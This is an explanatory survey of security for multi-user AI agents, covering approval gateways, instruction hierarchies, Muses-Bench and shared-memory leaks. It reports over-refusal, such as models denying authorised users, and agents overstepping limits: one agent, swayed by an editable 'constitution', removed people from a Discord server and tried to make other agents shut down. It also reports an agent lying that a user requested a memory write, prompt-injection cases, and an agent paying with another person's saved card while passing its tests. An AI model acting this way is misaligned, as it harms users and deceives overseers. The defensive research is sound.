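Software can make the same mistake even when it has a list of approvers. OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's Discord connection that let people who could send commands also approve pending ones by typing "/approve", even if they were not on the list. GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026) records a similar fault in Slack, where someone authorised to approve shell commands could also approve actions by plugins. In both cases the platform identified the sender correctly, but the software failed to check what that sender was allowed to approve.

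Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for a useful approval. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. They took the second condition from European payment rules, under which a payer's security code is valid only for the amount and payee shown on the screen.

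An approval can fail in what the person sees, what their device signs or what the system then executes. If the agent writes the description of the action, it can leave out a recipient. If the signature covers only a session, someone can reuse it for another action in that session. If the agent resubmits the action after approval, it can change the details.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to deal with all three. It places a gateway, a separate program on another machine, between the agent and anything it could damage. The gateway holds the credentials, so the agent can act only through it.

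### Bob's request and Carol's approval

Bob, who has no access to the usage log, asks the agent to send the March usage report to the lab's funder. The lab's policy requires Carol's approval because the log is hers. A web page the agent read earlier contained an injected instruction to copy reports to a stranger. A gateway like ASU would handle the request as follows.

1. The model requests a call that sends the March report to the funder, with a blind copy to the stranger.
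2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form, with the tool, every argument, the requester, the session and an expiry time. From this it calculates a digest, a short value that in practice changes if any detail changes.
3. The gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an approval number.
4. Carol opens the gateway's page on her phone. The gateway has written the approval card from the stored call, so the title lists both recipients. The agent's explanation, which mentions only the funder, appears in a box marked as untrusted. Carol refuses.
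5. The agent makes a new request without the copy, and Carol approves it. Her phone uses a passkey, a secret key held on the device, to sign a value calculated from the digest, the approval number and a random number.
6. The gateway checks the signature. When the agent returns with the approval number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call it stored. If the agent now tries to restore the blind copy, the digests don't match and the gateway sends nothing.

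In the published design, people approve their own agents' calls. The lab would have to add a rule naming Carol as the approver for this report, and the gateway would have to accept only her passkey. The gateway also needs to get Bob's identity from the harness, because the agent could give a false one.

Carol's phone does not display the value it signs, so she depends on the gateway's page to show the matching action. In their formal analysis, Kodathala and colleagues assume that the page does show it. They also assume that the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, and that nobody else can register the person's first passkey. Under these three assumptions, they proved that the gateway executes only what the person approved. When they removed any one assumption, their proof software found an attack.

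### How well the approvals worked

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials and replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for prompt injection. They used programs with assumed error rates instead of human approvers.

| Attack | Success against a weaker design | Success against ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the action, reusing the approval or extending it to a new recipient | 100% when the approval did not name the action | 0% |
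| False description, with an approver who compares the card and the task | 54% when the agent wrote the card | 3% |
| False description, with an approver who trusts the agent's text | 54% when the agent wrote the card | 54%, or 5% without the agent's text |
| Many requests until one succeeds | 100% without limits on requests | 45–60% |

Tying the approval to the action is the most dependable part because, once an approval exists, this protection doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is. The card helps only people who read it. Limiting the number of requests gives an attacker fewer chances but still leaves many, and a tired administrator might do worse than the simulated one.

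The researchers also tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers, since some products already let a model approve actions. The models refused 30% of attacks when shown the agent's own description and 98% when shown the gateway's card. In a test with a hidden blind copy, all 15 approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, while the descriptions caused no such refusals. Most of the refusals happened because the researchers used placeholder text instead of real email contents. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

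Confirming on a second device made almost no difference. A trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. However, the attacker didn't control that machine's display in any of the tests. On the lab server, an agent running under Carol's account might be able to interfere with a confirmation window under the same account, so confirming on her phone is a reasonable precaution.

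The study had no human participants, so its figures don't show how often Carol would notice a hidden recipient. They are better evidence about software, and existing tools did poorly. The researchers examined ten products and libraries for running agents, and could test whether eight approval mechanisms tied an approval to the action. Three passed, one passed partly, and the other four allowed the action to be changed after approval. In LangGraph, for instance, the agent executes whatever details are in its saved state when it resumes.

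### Scheduled runs

Some runs start without a message from anyone. In the version of OpenClaw that Shapira and colleagues used, the gateway prompted each agent every 30 minutes by default to follow a checklist in a file. Users could also schedule tasks for particular times.

In such a run, the harness should leave the speaker's identity empty and separately record who created the schedule. If it filled in the owner's name, the file's contents would carry the owner's authority, no matter who wrote them. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit. When later reminded to consult it, Ash followed new rules in the document, removed people from the Discord server and tried to make other agents shut down. An agent that read such a document on a schedule would not need the reminder.

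If Alice schedules a weekly summary of her results, the harness can record her as the principal, save her exact instruction, and ask her to confirm any change to that instruction. Before each run, it would check that the instruction matches the version she last gave or confirmed, and that she still has the rights the summary requires. Files and web pages that the agent reads during the run would have no authority of their own.

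The harness also has to record for itself how a run started. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent acting on its own falsely claimed that a user had asked it to write to its memory. The policy allowed such writes without approval, so the attack succeeded against every design, including ASU.

If a scheduled run needs an approval, there may be nobody to give it. OpenClaw's *exec approvals advanced* explains that a request counts as denied if no answer arrives in time. For Alice's summary, the worst result of this rule is a missing report, which she will probably notice.

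### Agents that claim to speak for someone

Suppose Bob's agent tells Alice's agent, "Alice has agreed to share her measurements." A socket or chat platform can confirm that the message came from Bob's agent, but not that Alice agreed. Alice's agent should give the claim no more authority than if Bob had typed it.

By default, OpenClaw lets an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox message every other agent's sessions on the same gateway. If Bob's agent writes into a session that Alice normally uses, the session key doesn't show that Alice sent the message. The receiving harness should record the sending agent and, if it can verify this, the person that agent works for. Tokens that name both can carry this information between systems.

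Agreement between agents doesn't confirm who gave an instruction either. The two Claude agents that rejected the false Andy reassured each other, but both relied on the same Discord account. Agents can still give each other useful warnings. In another case, one of the two refused a researcher's request to move a file, but the other moved it. After they discussed the request, the agent that had moved the file said it would stop accepting such requests from her. Such a warning needs less proof than a message that grants access, because acting on it only makes an agent more cautious.

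Alice's agent could ask for her signed approval of the specific transfer. ASU keeps a record of signed approvals, which anyone with the user's public key can check. The signature would show that Alice's passkey was used to approve sharing those measurements with Bob, no matter which agent delivered the record. If there is no signed approval, Alice's harness can ask her directly.

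## How a model represents and ranks several users

Even after the harness identifies who sent each message, the model has to track what each person wants and choose between them when they disagree. Suppose Carol tells the lab's agent to restart the server tonight for an update, and Bob tells it to keep his simulation running until morning. Both are entitled to make their requests, so checking their rights does not settle whose request the agent should follow.

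### One role for all users

A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, each with a role. The "system" role holds standing instructions from whoever configured the agent, the "user" role holds what people type, and the "assistant" role holds the model's earlier replies. Some formats add a role for developers, and tool results usually have their own. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, compare the usual format with two that accommodate several people:

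| Format | Roles in the input | Where the model finds the speaker's name |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chat format | system, user, assistant | Nowhere |
| Names written into the user role | system, user, assistant | In the text of the user message |
| A role for each user | system, Carol, Bob, assistant | In the role itself |

Yang and colleagues tested interfaces that had no separate roles for different users, so they wrote the users' names into the text. They tried three formats: the name followed by "says", the name followed by a colon, and tags around each person's words. In their tests of access to secrets, the choice of format mattered much less than the choice of model.

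A model can read such text much as a person reads the minutes of a meeting. But Bob can pose as Carol by typing her name. A separate role would put the name in markers that the harness adds and users normally can't type.

However, developers have to train a model to use each role, and they cannot train it on the members of every lab. A workable version would probably need general roles, such as "first user" and "second user", and a description of what each may decide. Yang and colleagues recommend research on such formats but did not test any, so there is no evidence yet that the formats would reduce errors.

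### How training builds in one person's aims

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it prompts paired with good responses and adjust it to make those responses more likely. For a prompt x and a response y made up of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, they minimise

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each piece after the prompt and the earlier pieces. Everything that anyone typed is part of the one prompt x, and there is one correct response.

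In the second stage, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model that gives each response a score r(x, y), called the reward. They maximise

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. This pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The developers then train the chat model to produce responses with high scores.

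Suppose a user in a training example asks for a summary of a colleague's unpublished results. A reviewer who sees only this request may prefer the response that supplies the summary. The colleague is not in the conversation, so the score does not reflect her loss. Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of training merges different people's goals into one objective and leaves the model without an explicit way to represent who wants what.

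A single score does not have to cause this problem. A reviewer who knew what the colleague wanted could prefer the refusal, and the reward would then reflect the colleague's interests. Yang et al. tested only finished models, so their experiments show how those models behave with several users but not whether the training format causes that behavior.

### A weighted sum within fixed rules

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as a choice among possible actions. The agent should find the action a that gives the largest value of

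Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), with a in F(S, Π).

The symbols have these meanings (S replaces a longer symbol in the original):

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | An action, such as a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something |
| i | A number identifying each user, from 1 to N for N users |
| Σᵢ | The sum over all users |
| wᵢ | The weight of user i's interests, which is zero or more and which someone outside the model sets |
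| Uᵢ | User i's utility, a number for how well the action serves that user's task, privacy and preferences |
| Cᵢ | User i's private information |
| pᵢ | User i's level of authority |
| S | Information that the users share |
| Π | The written policy on precedence and access |
| F(S, Π) | The set of actions that the policy allows, given the shared information |

The policy can contain two kinds of strict rule. A precedence rule forbids satisfying one user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking user. An access rule forbids revealing private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

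For the restart, suppose Carol's weight is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3. The agent could wait until six in the morning (action A) or restart the server tonight (action B):

| Action | Carol's utility | Bob's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: restart at six | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 |
| B: restart tonight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 |

Without a precedence rule, the agent should choose A. Carol has most of the weight, but Bob gains much more from the delay than she loses. B would have the higher sum only if her weight exceeded 0.8. With a precedence rule that puts Carol first, A is not in the allowed set because it helps Bob at the expense of her request, so the agent should choose B however much Bob loses.

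Which result is better depends on facts the numbers don't include. If the update repairs a serious security fault, Carol's request should take priority. If it is routine, she might not mind waiting, and the agent could ask her.

Access rules apply regardless of the weighted sum. Suppose a third action would give Carol and Bob a utility of 0.9 each, but only by showing Bob one of Alice's private files. Its weighted sum would be 0.9, the highest, but the agent would still have to reject it.

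It is also hard to know where the utilities would come from. Bob knows how much he needs the simulation, but if the agent relied on his word, he would have a reason to exaggerate. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the weights, utilities and rules in advance, so their experiments test whether models obey a stated policy, not whether they can weigh people's interests fairly.

### Three tests with simulated users

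Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios. In the first, two to ten people with different levels of authority give the model instructions. In one version, the model has to list the requests it would accept. In another, it has to carry them out, and a program checks simple requirements such as a word limit.

In the second scenario, the model holds a secret and a list of the people who are allowed to know it. Others try to get the secret over several rounds, sometimes by falsely claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role. In the third, the model has to arrange a meeting, and in half of the cases people reveal some of their constraints only when asked. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users in both scenarios.

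Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. These are the scores out of 100 for five of them:

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
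| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 |

The first column reports F₁, which falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. F₁ equals twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the number the model accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If two requests are valid and the model accepts both and an invalid one, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8, or 80 out of 100.

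Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted. The accuracy of GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

Models often protected secrets less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. An older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused one unauthorised request but revealed a confidential session ID after the person gave a pretext, while still insisting that it could not give direct access. A test with only one request for a secret would miss such failures.

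Other models kept secrets by refusing people who were entitled to know them. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing to unauthorised users, but served authorised users in only about 60% of cases. If the lab used such a model to guard a shared password, Bob would rarely get it improperly, but Alice would often fail to get it, and Carol might then give it to her in a less secure way.

GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model can keep secrets in this test without refusing many legitimate requests. But nearly one in five of its attempts to arrange a meeting failed, and every other model did worse.

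In the second scenario, the secret is in the model's input and the model decides who receives it. Earlier designs in which the kernel checks the requester's rights would keep the secret out of Bob's session. The scores therefore show what happens when an operator relies on the model to control access, as OpenClaw's shared gateways do for anything the agent can read.

### Comparisons with a single user

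A model might make these errors even with one user, because the tasks are hard. Yang and colleagues checked this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, all older than the best in the main test.

Scheduling meetings gave the clearest result. When the researchers kept every participant's constraints but had one organiser speak for them all, every model's success rate rose, by 15 to 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that dealing with several people causes much of the difficulty, although one organiser who can consult everyone's calendar is probably also easier to negotiate with.

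When the task was keeping secrets, all four models served authorised users better if those users were alone with the model. GPT-5.2's score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, so its refusals in the main test were largely a reaction to the other people in the conversation. The effect on privacy differed by model. When an attacker was alone with GPT-5.2, its privacy score fell from 100 to 68.1, apparently because the presence of legitimate users had made it more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets better when it faced the attacker alone.

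When instructions conflicted, the researchers gave each model only the highest-ranking person's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7.1 points worse. So the lower accuracy under conflict does not always come from having to choose between people.

Job titles also affected one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test, the prompt tied authority to ownership of the task and usually gave the most authority to an intern or someone else in a junior post. Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower when titles conflicted with authority, while the other three models followed the stated ranks. In the lab, a model with this tendency might favour a professor over Bob even on a project that Bob runs.

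### Written policies and a gate in front of the model

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies for conflicting instructions. The first added a policy to the prompt that listed everyone's verified identity, role and authority and set out a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 5.8 points worse. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance. A clear statement of who decides what is still worth writing, but an operator has to test whether a particular model follows it.

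The second remedy was a gate that passed only the highest-ranking users' requests to the model. In tests on two models, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5.2, though the drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a gate can remove context the model needs.

This gate was only a diagnostic tool, because it was given in advance whose requests should count. A practical gate would first have to detect whether requests conflict. If Bob asked for help with a graph while Carol was planning the restart, his request would not interfere with her work, so removing it would have no benefit.

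The benchmark has other limits. All the people and organisations in it are invented. Human reviewers checked only 60 of the cases and mostly found them plausible. Success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the users, so those scores depend partly on the simulation. The developers of several tested models have since released newer ones.

### Training models to rank their sources

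Developers already train models to prioritize some instructions over others. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The hierarchy ranks instructions by message role, usually placing system instructions above users' and users' above tool results, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

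Many attacks fit this pattern. When someone tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, a user instruction conflicts with a system instruction. When Dave's bug report contains an injected command, a tool result conflicts with Alice's request.

The training is difficult because a model can learn to pass by refusing too much. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training tasks that OpenAI designed to avoid such shortcuts. After training on them against continually updated attacks, GPT-5-Mini followed the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model became more helpful in general safety tests. This suggests training can improve obedience to a ranking without making a model refuse more.

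But the hierarchy ranks channels rather than people, so Carol, Bob and Alice have equal authority because they all write in the user role. The lab could put Carol's messages in the system role, but then she would outrank Alice on everything, including what happens to Alice's referee reports. Conversely, if the agent uses a tool to fetch a chat channel, a genuine instruction from Carol arrives as a tool result, which has no authority by default.

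A hierarchy also applies only when instructions conflict. If Bob asks for the referee reports and nobody has told the agent to keep them private, his request conflicts with no higher instruction, and the agent needs separate access rules to decide whether he may see them.

Zhang and colleagues try to remove the first limitation by letting the harness attach a number to each instruction, with lower numbers taking priority. A single message can then contain instructions of many ranks. They tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, such as writing a program under conflicting rules about its style. The best models passed fewer than half, and results got worse as the number of levels increased. Changing only how the prompt expressed the ranks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 points.

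A model failed the whole task if it missed one instruction. The programming tasks had an average of six style rules that took priority. A model that followed each rule 87% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all six only about 43% of the time. The low scores therefore do not mean that models get most individual conflicts wrong. However, none of the conflicts came from an attacker, and a user trying to get their own instructions followed over others' could make the task harder.

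The rule for ties would also cause trouble in a group. When two instructions have the same number, the model should follow the later one. If Alice and Bob have equal authority over the shared code and disagree about a change, the model would follow whoever spoke last, so they could keep reversing each other's decisions.

### The published rules for GPT and Claude

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out a similar order, called the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's own limits come first in the version of 29 October. Developers can shape their applications within those limits, and users can give the model any instructions that both OpenAI and the developer allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the order fundamentally unchanged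 from earlier versions.

Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, also describes a hierarchy of principals. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of how harnesses assign authority to text, calls this hierarchy "explicitly non-strict", meaning that the higher principal does not automatically win every conflict. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an account of good character.

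Neither order ranks Carol above Bob, because both are users. But an operator's instructions generally rank above users', so the lab can rank them in its own instructions, for example by stating that Carol decides when to restart the server. The written policy in Muses-Bench had mixed results, so such a statement may not be enough.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October version moved the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects from the highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This change matters more on a shared host than on a laptop, where the person who accepts the side effects usually also suffers them. On the lab server, Bob could tell the agent not to worry about heavy disk use that slows down Alice's work. Mowshowitz passes on an assessment by Claude Opus that users could already do this, so the practical difference may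 be small.

### Harness-MU

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move most of the ranking out of the shared conversation. They argue that who has access, what is restricted and whose instructions come first are facts that the harness already knows, and that it should enforce them itself. Suppose Alice and Bob both ask the agent for the password to the lab's backups, which only Alice may have. Harness-MU would handle their requests in four steps:

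1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up what each person may see before any model runs.
2. The Mediator uses a model to write a short plan for each person. Here it would plan to give Alice the password, and to refuse Bob politely and offer him other help. The harness supplies their rights, which the model must not change.
3. A separate Worker, also a model, answers each person. Alice's Worker sees her conversation but not Bob's, so nothing Bob writes can influence her answer directly.
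4. The ComplianceChecker, which is ordinary code, searches each reply for protected text. If Bob's reply contains the password, the code replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

When instructions conflict, the Mediator gives priority to the highest-ranking person and keeps compatible requests from the others. If Carol outranks Bob and they want a notice to end with different phrases, the Mediator uses Carol's phrase but can still include the three bullet points Bob asked for. The ComplianceChecker tests the result and sends it back for revision if it breaks a rule.

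Fan and colleagues compared Harness-MU with a single shared conversation on two of the Muses-Bench scenarios. These are the percentages without and with Harness-MU:

| Model | Authorised users served | Instructions followed under conflict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.7 → 98.9 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.5 → 99.2 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7 → 99.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 25.7 → 58.9 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

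The improvement for authorised users is convincing because it agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that models serve these users better when nobody else is in the conversation. The ComplianceChecker never wrongly blocked an authorised user, but it did not contribute to the improvement because it can't make a model more helpful.

The privacy result is weaker evidence. Harness-MU scored 100% with every model, but that was almost guaranteed, because the ComplianceChecker blocks any reply that contains a string from a protected list, and the privacy score counts a leak when a reply contains one of the same strings. The list works for a password but would not work for Alice's referee reports, because the agent could reveal an opinion in them without repeating a sentence.

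Separate conversations alone did little for privacy in at least one case. Before the ComplianceChecker acted, DeepSeek's replies under Harness-MU scored 93.2%, compared with 92.6% in the shared conversation. This suggests that some Workers had the secret in their input even when answering someone not entitled to it. Withholding the secret from those Workers would be safer.

The instruction scores also benefit because the code that asks for revisions runs the same checks as the benchmark. This explains only a small part of the gain for GPT-4.1 nano, which had already reached 71.6% under conflict before any revision.

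Running a model separately for each person costs more because it processes much more text. But with DeepSeek, the system finished 11% sooner than the shared conversation, because the Workers ran at the same time and each processed less text. All the users were simulated, and one model played all the attackers, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

### Teaching the model or enforcing rules outside it

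Fan and colleagues argue for enforcement outside the model on the grounds that training changes only how likely a model is to behave well, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Code that never gives Bob's session the password protects the password however he phrases his request. Yang and colleagues also conclude from the leaks they found that authority should be checked outside the model, but they caution against assuming that filtering requests is enough.

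The argument for teaching the model is that code can enforce only rules that someone has written in a form it can check. A program can check whether Bob may open a file, but it can't easily detect that "finish my simulation" conflicts with "restart tonight", or that a remark about a reviewer's mood reveals what a referee report says. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* similarly argues that models should understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

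Training may create problems of its own. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents that represent one person, the principal, to another whose interests may differ, such as a seller's agent talking to a buyer. They tested 13 models and counted it as harm when an agent leaked private facts, gave in to pressure or refused the principal's legitimate requests. Nine models caused harm in less than 20% of cases. Three others did so in more than half, almost always by refusing too much. Instructions to distrust the other party made some agents mistake the principal for that party. On 12 items designed to reveal this error, tagging each message with its intended reader reduced the resulting refusals from nine to three. The tag still helped when the other party tried to fake it.

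Li and Shi tried several prompts and training methods, and each one either reduced leaks and increased refusals or did the opposite. They conclude that the trade-off is structural. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 36 main test items and the methods they tried, and they did most of the training on small models. GLM-5.3's results on Muses-Bench and the training of GPT-5-Mini by Guo and colleagues suggest that a model can improve on one measure without getting much worse on the other, but the tasks differ, so neither result directly refutes Li and Shi. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on people's behalf.

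The two approaches suit different decisions, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. If the lab can state a rule in terms of files, accounts and tools, the harness or kernel should enforce it. The model then chooses only among actions that the rules allow. A wrong choice might annoy Bob or delay Carol's restart, but it would not give either of them Alice's private files.

### Who should set the ranks

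Muses-Bench gives chief executives the highest authority and interns the lowest. Yang and colleagues stress that this is a setting for their experiment and not a recommendation. In real use, they want authority to come from an explicit policy that others can inspect, based on ownership, delegation and consent. They warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

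One ranking would not suit the lab anyway, because different people are responsible for different things:

| Decision | Whose instruction prevails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When to restart the server | Carol's | She administers it |
| Who may read the referee reports | Alice's | They are hers |
| How to change the shared code | Alice's and Bob's together | They both maintain it |
| How to label Dave's bug report | Alice's or Bob's | Dave can report a bug but has no authority in the lab |

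This resembles Lampson's access matrix, but it covers decisions instead of files. When Alice and Bob disagree about the code, the agent should leave it unchanged and tell them both about the disagreement, instead of following whoever wrote last.

If the lab does not write such a policy, the model's training will settle these conflicts by default. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for its chain of command. It said that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people. A model that favours the more senior job title, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, makes a similar decision for the lab on a smaller scale.

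Carol configures the agent, so she is the obvious person to enter the policy, but she should not decide its contents alone. She could easily give herself the last word on everything, as the superuser can bypass every file permission. The lab's members could agree on the table and let everyone read it. Yang and colleagues add that users should be able to contest an agent's decision. If the agent refuses Bob because of Carol's instruction, it should tell him which rule it applied and whom to ask for a change, as long as the explanation reveals nothing private.

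## Keeping one user's information from another

File permissions control who can open Alice's referee report, but not where its contents go afterwards. When an agent opens the report for her, the text enters the agent's input, and perhaps also saved notes, logs and drafts. If the same agent later works for Bob, it can reveal the text to him through any of these, even though he doesn't have permission to open the file.

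### From Alice's session to Bob's answer

Suppose Carol has set up one agent for the lab, with a memory that all its users share. Alice is refereeing a paper by Professor Lind and plans to recommend rejection. Bob is applying for a grant with Lind.

1. Alice asks the agent to shorten her report. The harness opens the file and adds its text to the context window, the input that the model reads at each step.
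2. When the session ends, the harness saves a transcript and asks the model to note anything useful for later. The model writes that Lind's paper has a serious statistical flaw.
3. The harness stores the note in the shared memory without an owner. The file that holds it belongs to the agent's service account.
4. A week later, Bob asks for help with his grant application. The harness searches the memory for related notes, finds Lind's name and adds the note to the model's input.
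5. The model suggests that Bob bring in a statistician, given the flaw in Lind's new paper.

Bob asked an innocent question, and nobody attacked the agent. If the harness had opened files with his rights, it could not have opened the report for him, but the note was a new file that the service account could read for anyone. Saved memory is only one of the routes:

| Place | How Alice's information gets in | How it can reach Bob |
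|---|---|---|
| Context window | Her requests, her files and the output of tools | He writes in the same conversation |
| Saved memory | The agent summarises her session | A search for his request returns her note |
| Transcripts | The harness records her session | His agent opens or searches the record |
| Caches | Software keeps recent results for reuse | It returns her result to him |
| Work files | The agent writes drafts, logs and scripts | He or his agent opens them in a shared directory |
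| Instruction files | The agent records a preference or a project rule | His agent loads the file whenever it starts |

OpenClaw's session visibility setting is "all" by default, so an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway. A sandbox restricts which sessions the agent inside it can read, but does not hide that agent's transcripts from agents outside. An administrator can change the setting to limit an agent to its own sessions.

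A cache can give one user's data to another even when the application itself has no error. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a 2023 fault in ChatGPT. When a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, part of the reply stayed in a connection that the software reused, and the next user received it. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards leaked for nine hours.

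Instruction files can carry injected instructions, as well as information, from one user to another. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an injection in one of these files, or in saved memory, loads again each time the agent starts. If Dave's bug report led Alice's agent to add a line to the project's instruction file, the line would affect Bob's sessions too.

### Accidental mixing in shared memory

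Mixing one user's information with another's can spoil an answer without revealing any secret. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where an agent takes a convention that suits one user and applies it to another. In a simulated workplace chat, one user accepted the agent's explanation that the channel #general was only for official announcements. When another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, the agent posted it in #random.

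The researchers wrote 34 such conventions for agents that ran on GPT-4o and answered questions about hospital records or managed a Slack workspace. They paired each convention with later tasks that the agent could do correctly without the shared history. When the agent had that history, 57% to 71% of the runs went wrong, depending on the data. For one hospital database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

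They then had a model remove personal conventions from each interaction before the agent stored it. Failures in Slack fell from 57% to 6%. Failures with the hospital databases fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the memory also held program code that still applied a convention after the model had removed its description. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose related tasks. The figures therefore show that an agent easily misapplies a convention in such situations, but not how often they arise in a real team.

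Credentials in shared memory can do more direct harm. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a single store holding 763 logins from 99 simulated users. Another user's login appeared in the top five search results for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. But agents rarely used those logins. An agent running a DeepSeek model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

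The risk was much higher when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's. In that case, all seven models used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed every official test of the task, because the tests checked that it bought the earbuds but not whose card it used.

Naming the owner in each note, with everything else unchanged, reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. Wrong names brought back most of the misuse, so the harness should take the name from the verified login, not from the model. The model can still ignore a correct name. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents sometimes applied another user's preferences, such as flying business class, even though the prompt gave the source of each preference and told them to treat other people's preferences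 as weak hints.

Access rules outside the model are more reliable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which three methods each blocked leaks between simulated users: a separate store for each user, a search that filters by owner, and a check on the owner of each result before it enters the prompt. *AIM* (2026) presents a memory system that applies access rules in the search index, so one user's private notes never appear in another user's results.

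All these methods depend on the note being marked correctly. If the model files the remark about Lind's statistics as general knowledge, the rules will let Bob's agent read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, proposes that a write to shared memory may keep or narrow the information's audience but never widen it. To follow that rule, the harness has to track each note's sources and who may read them.

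### Confining a program that has seen a secret

Designers of time-sharing systems asked a similar question about programs that customers did not fully trust. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. He observed that the customer can see evidence of poor work in the program's output but usually has no evidence of a leak.

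The service could store the data until the service's owner next called it, write the data to a file, send them in a message or encode them in the bill. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could decode the data from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because the system's designers never meant it to carry information.

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. His second was that any program it calls must be trusted or also confined. Finally, the caller must decide what the program puts into its other outputs, including the bill and its effect on the system's load. This last rule could be expensive to enforce, so Lampson suggested that some customers might settle for a limit on how much information could escape.

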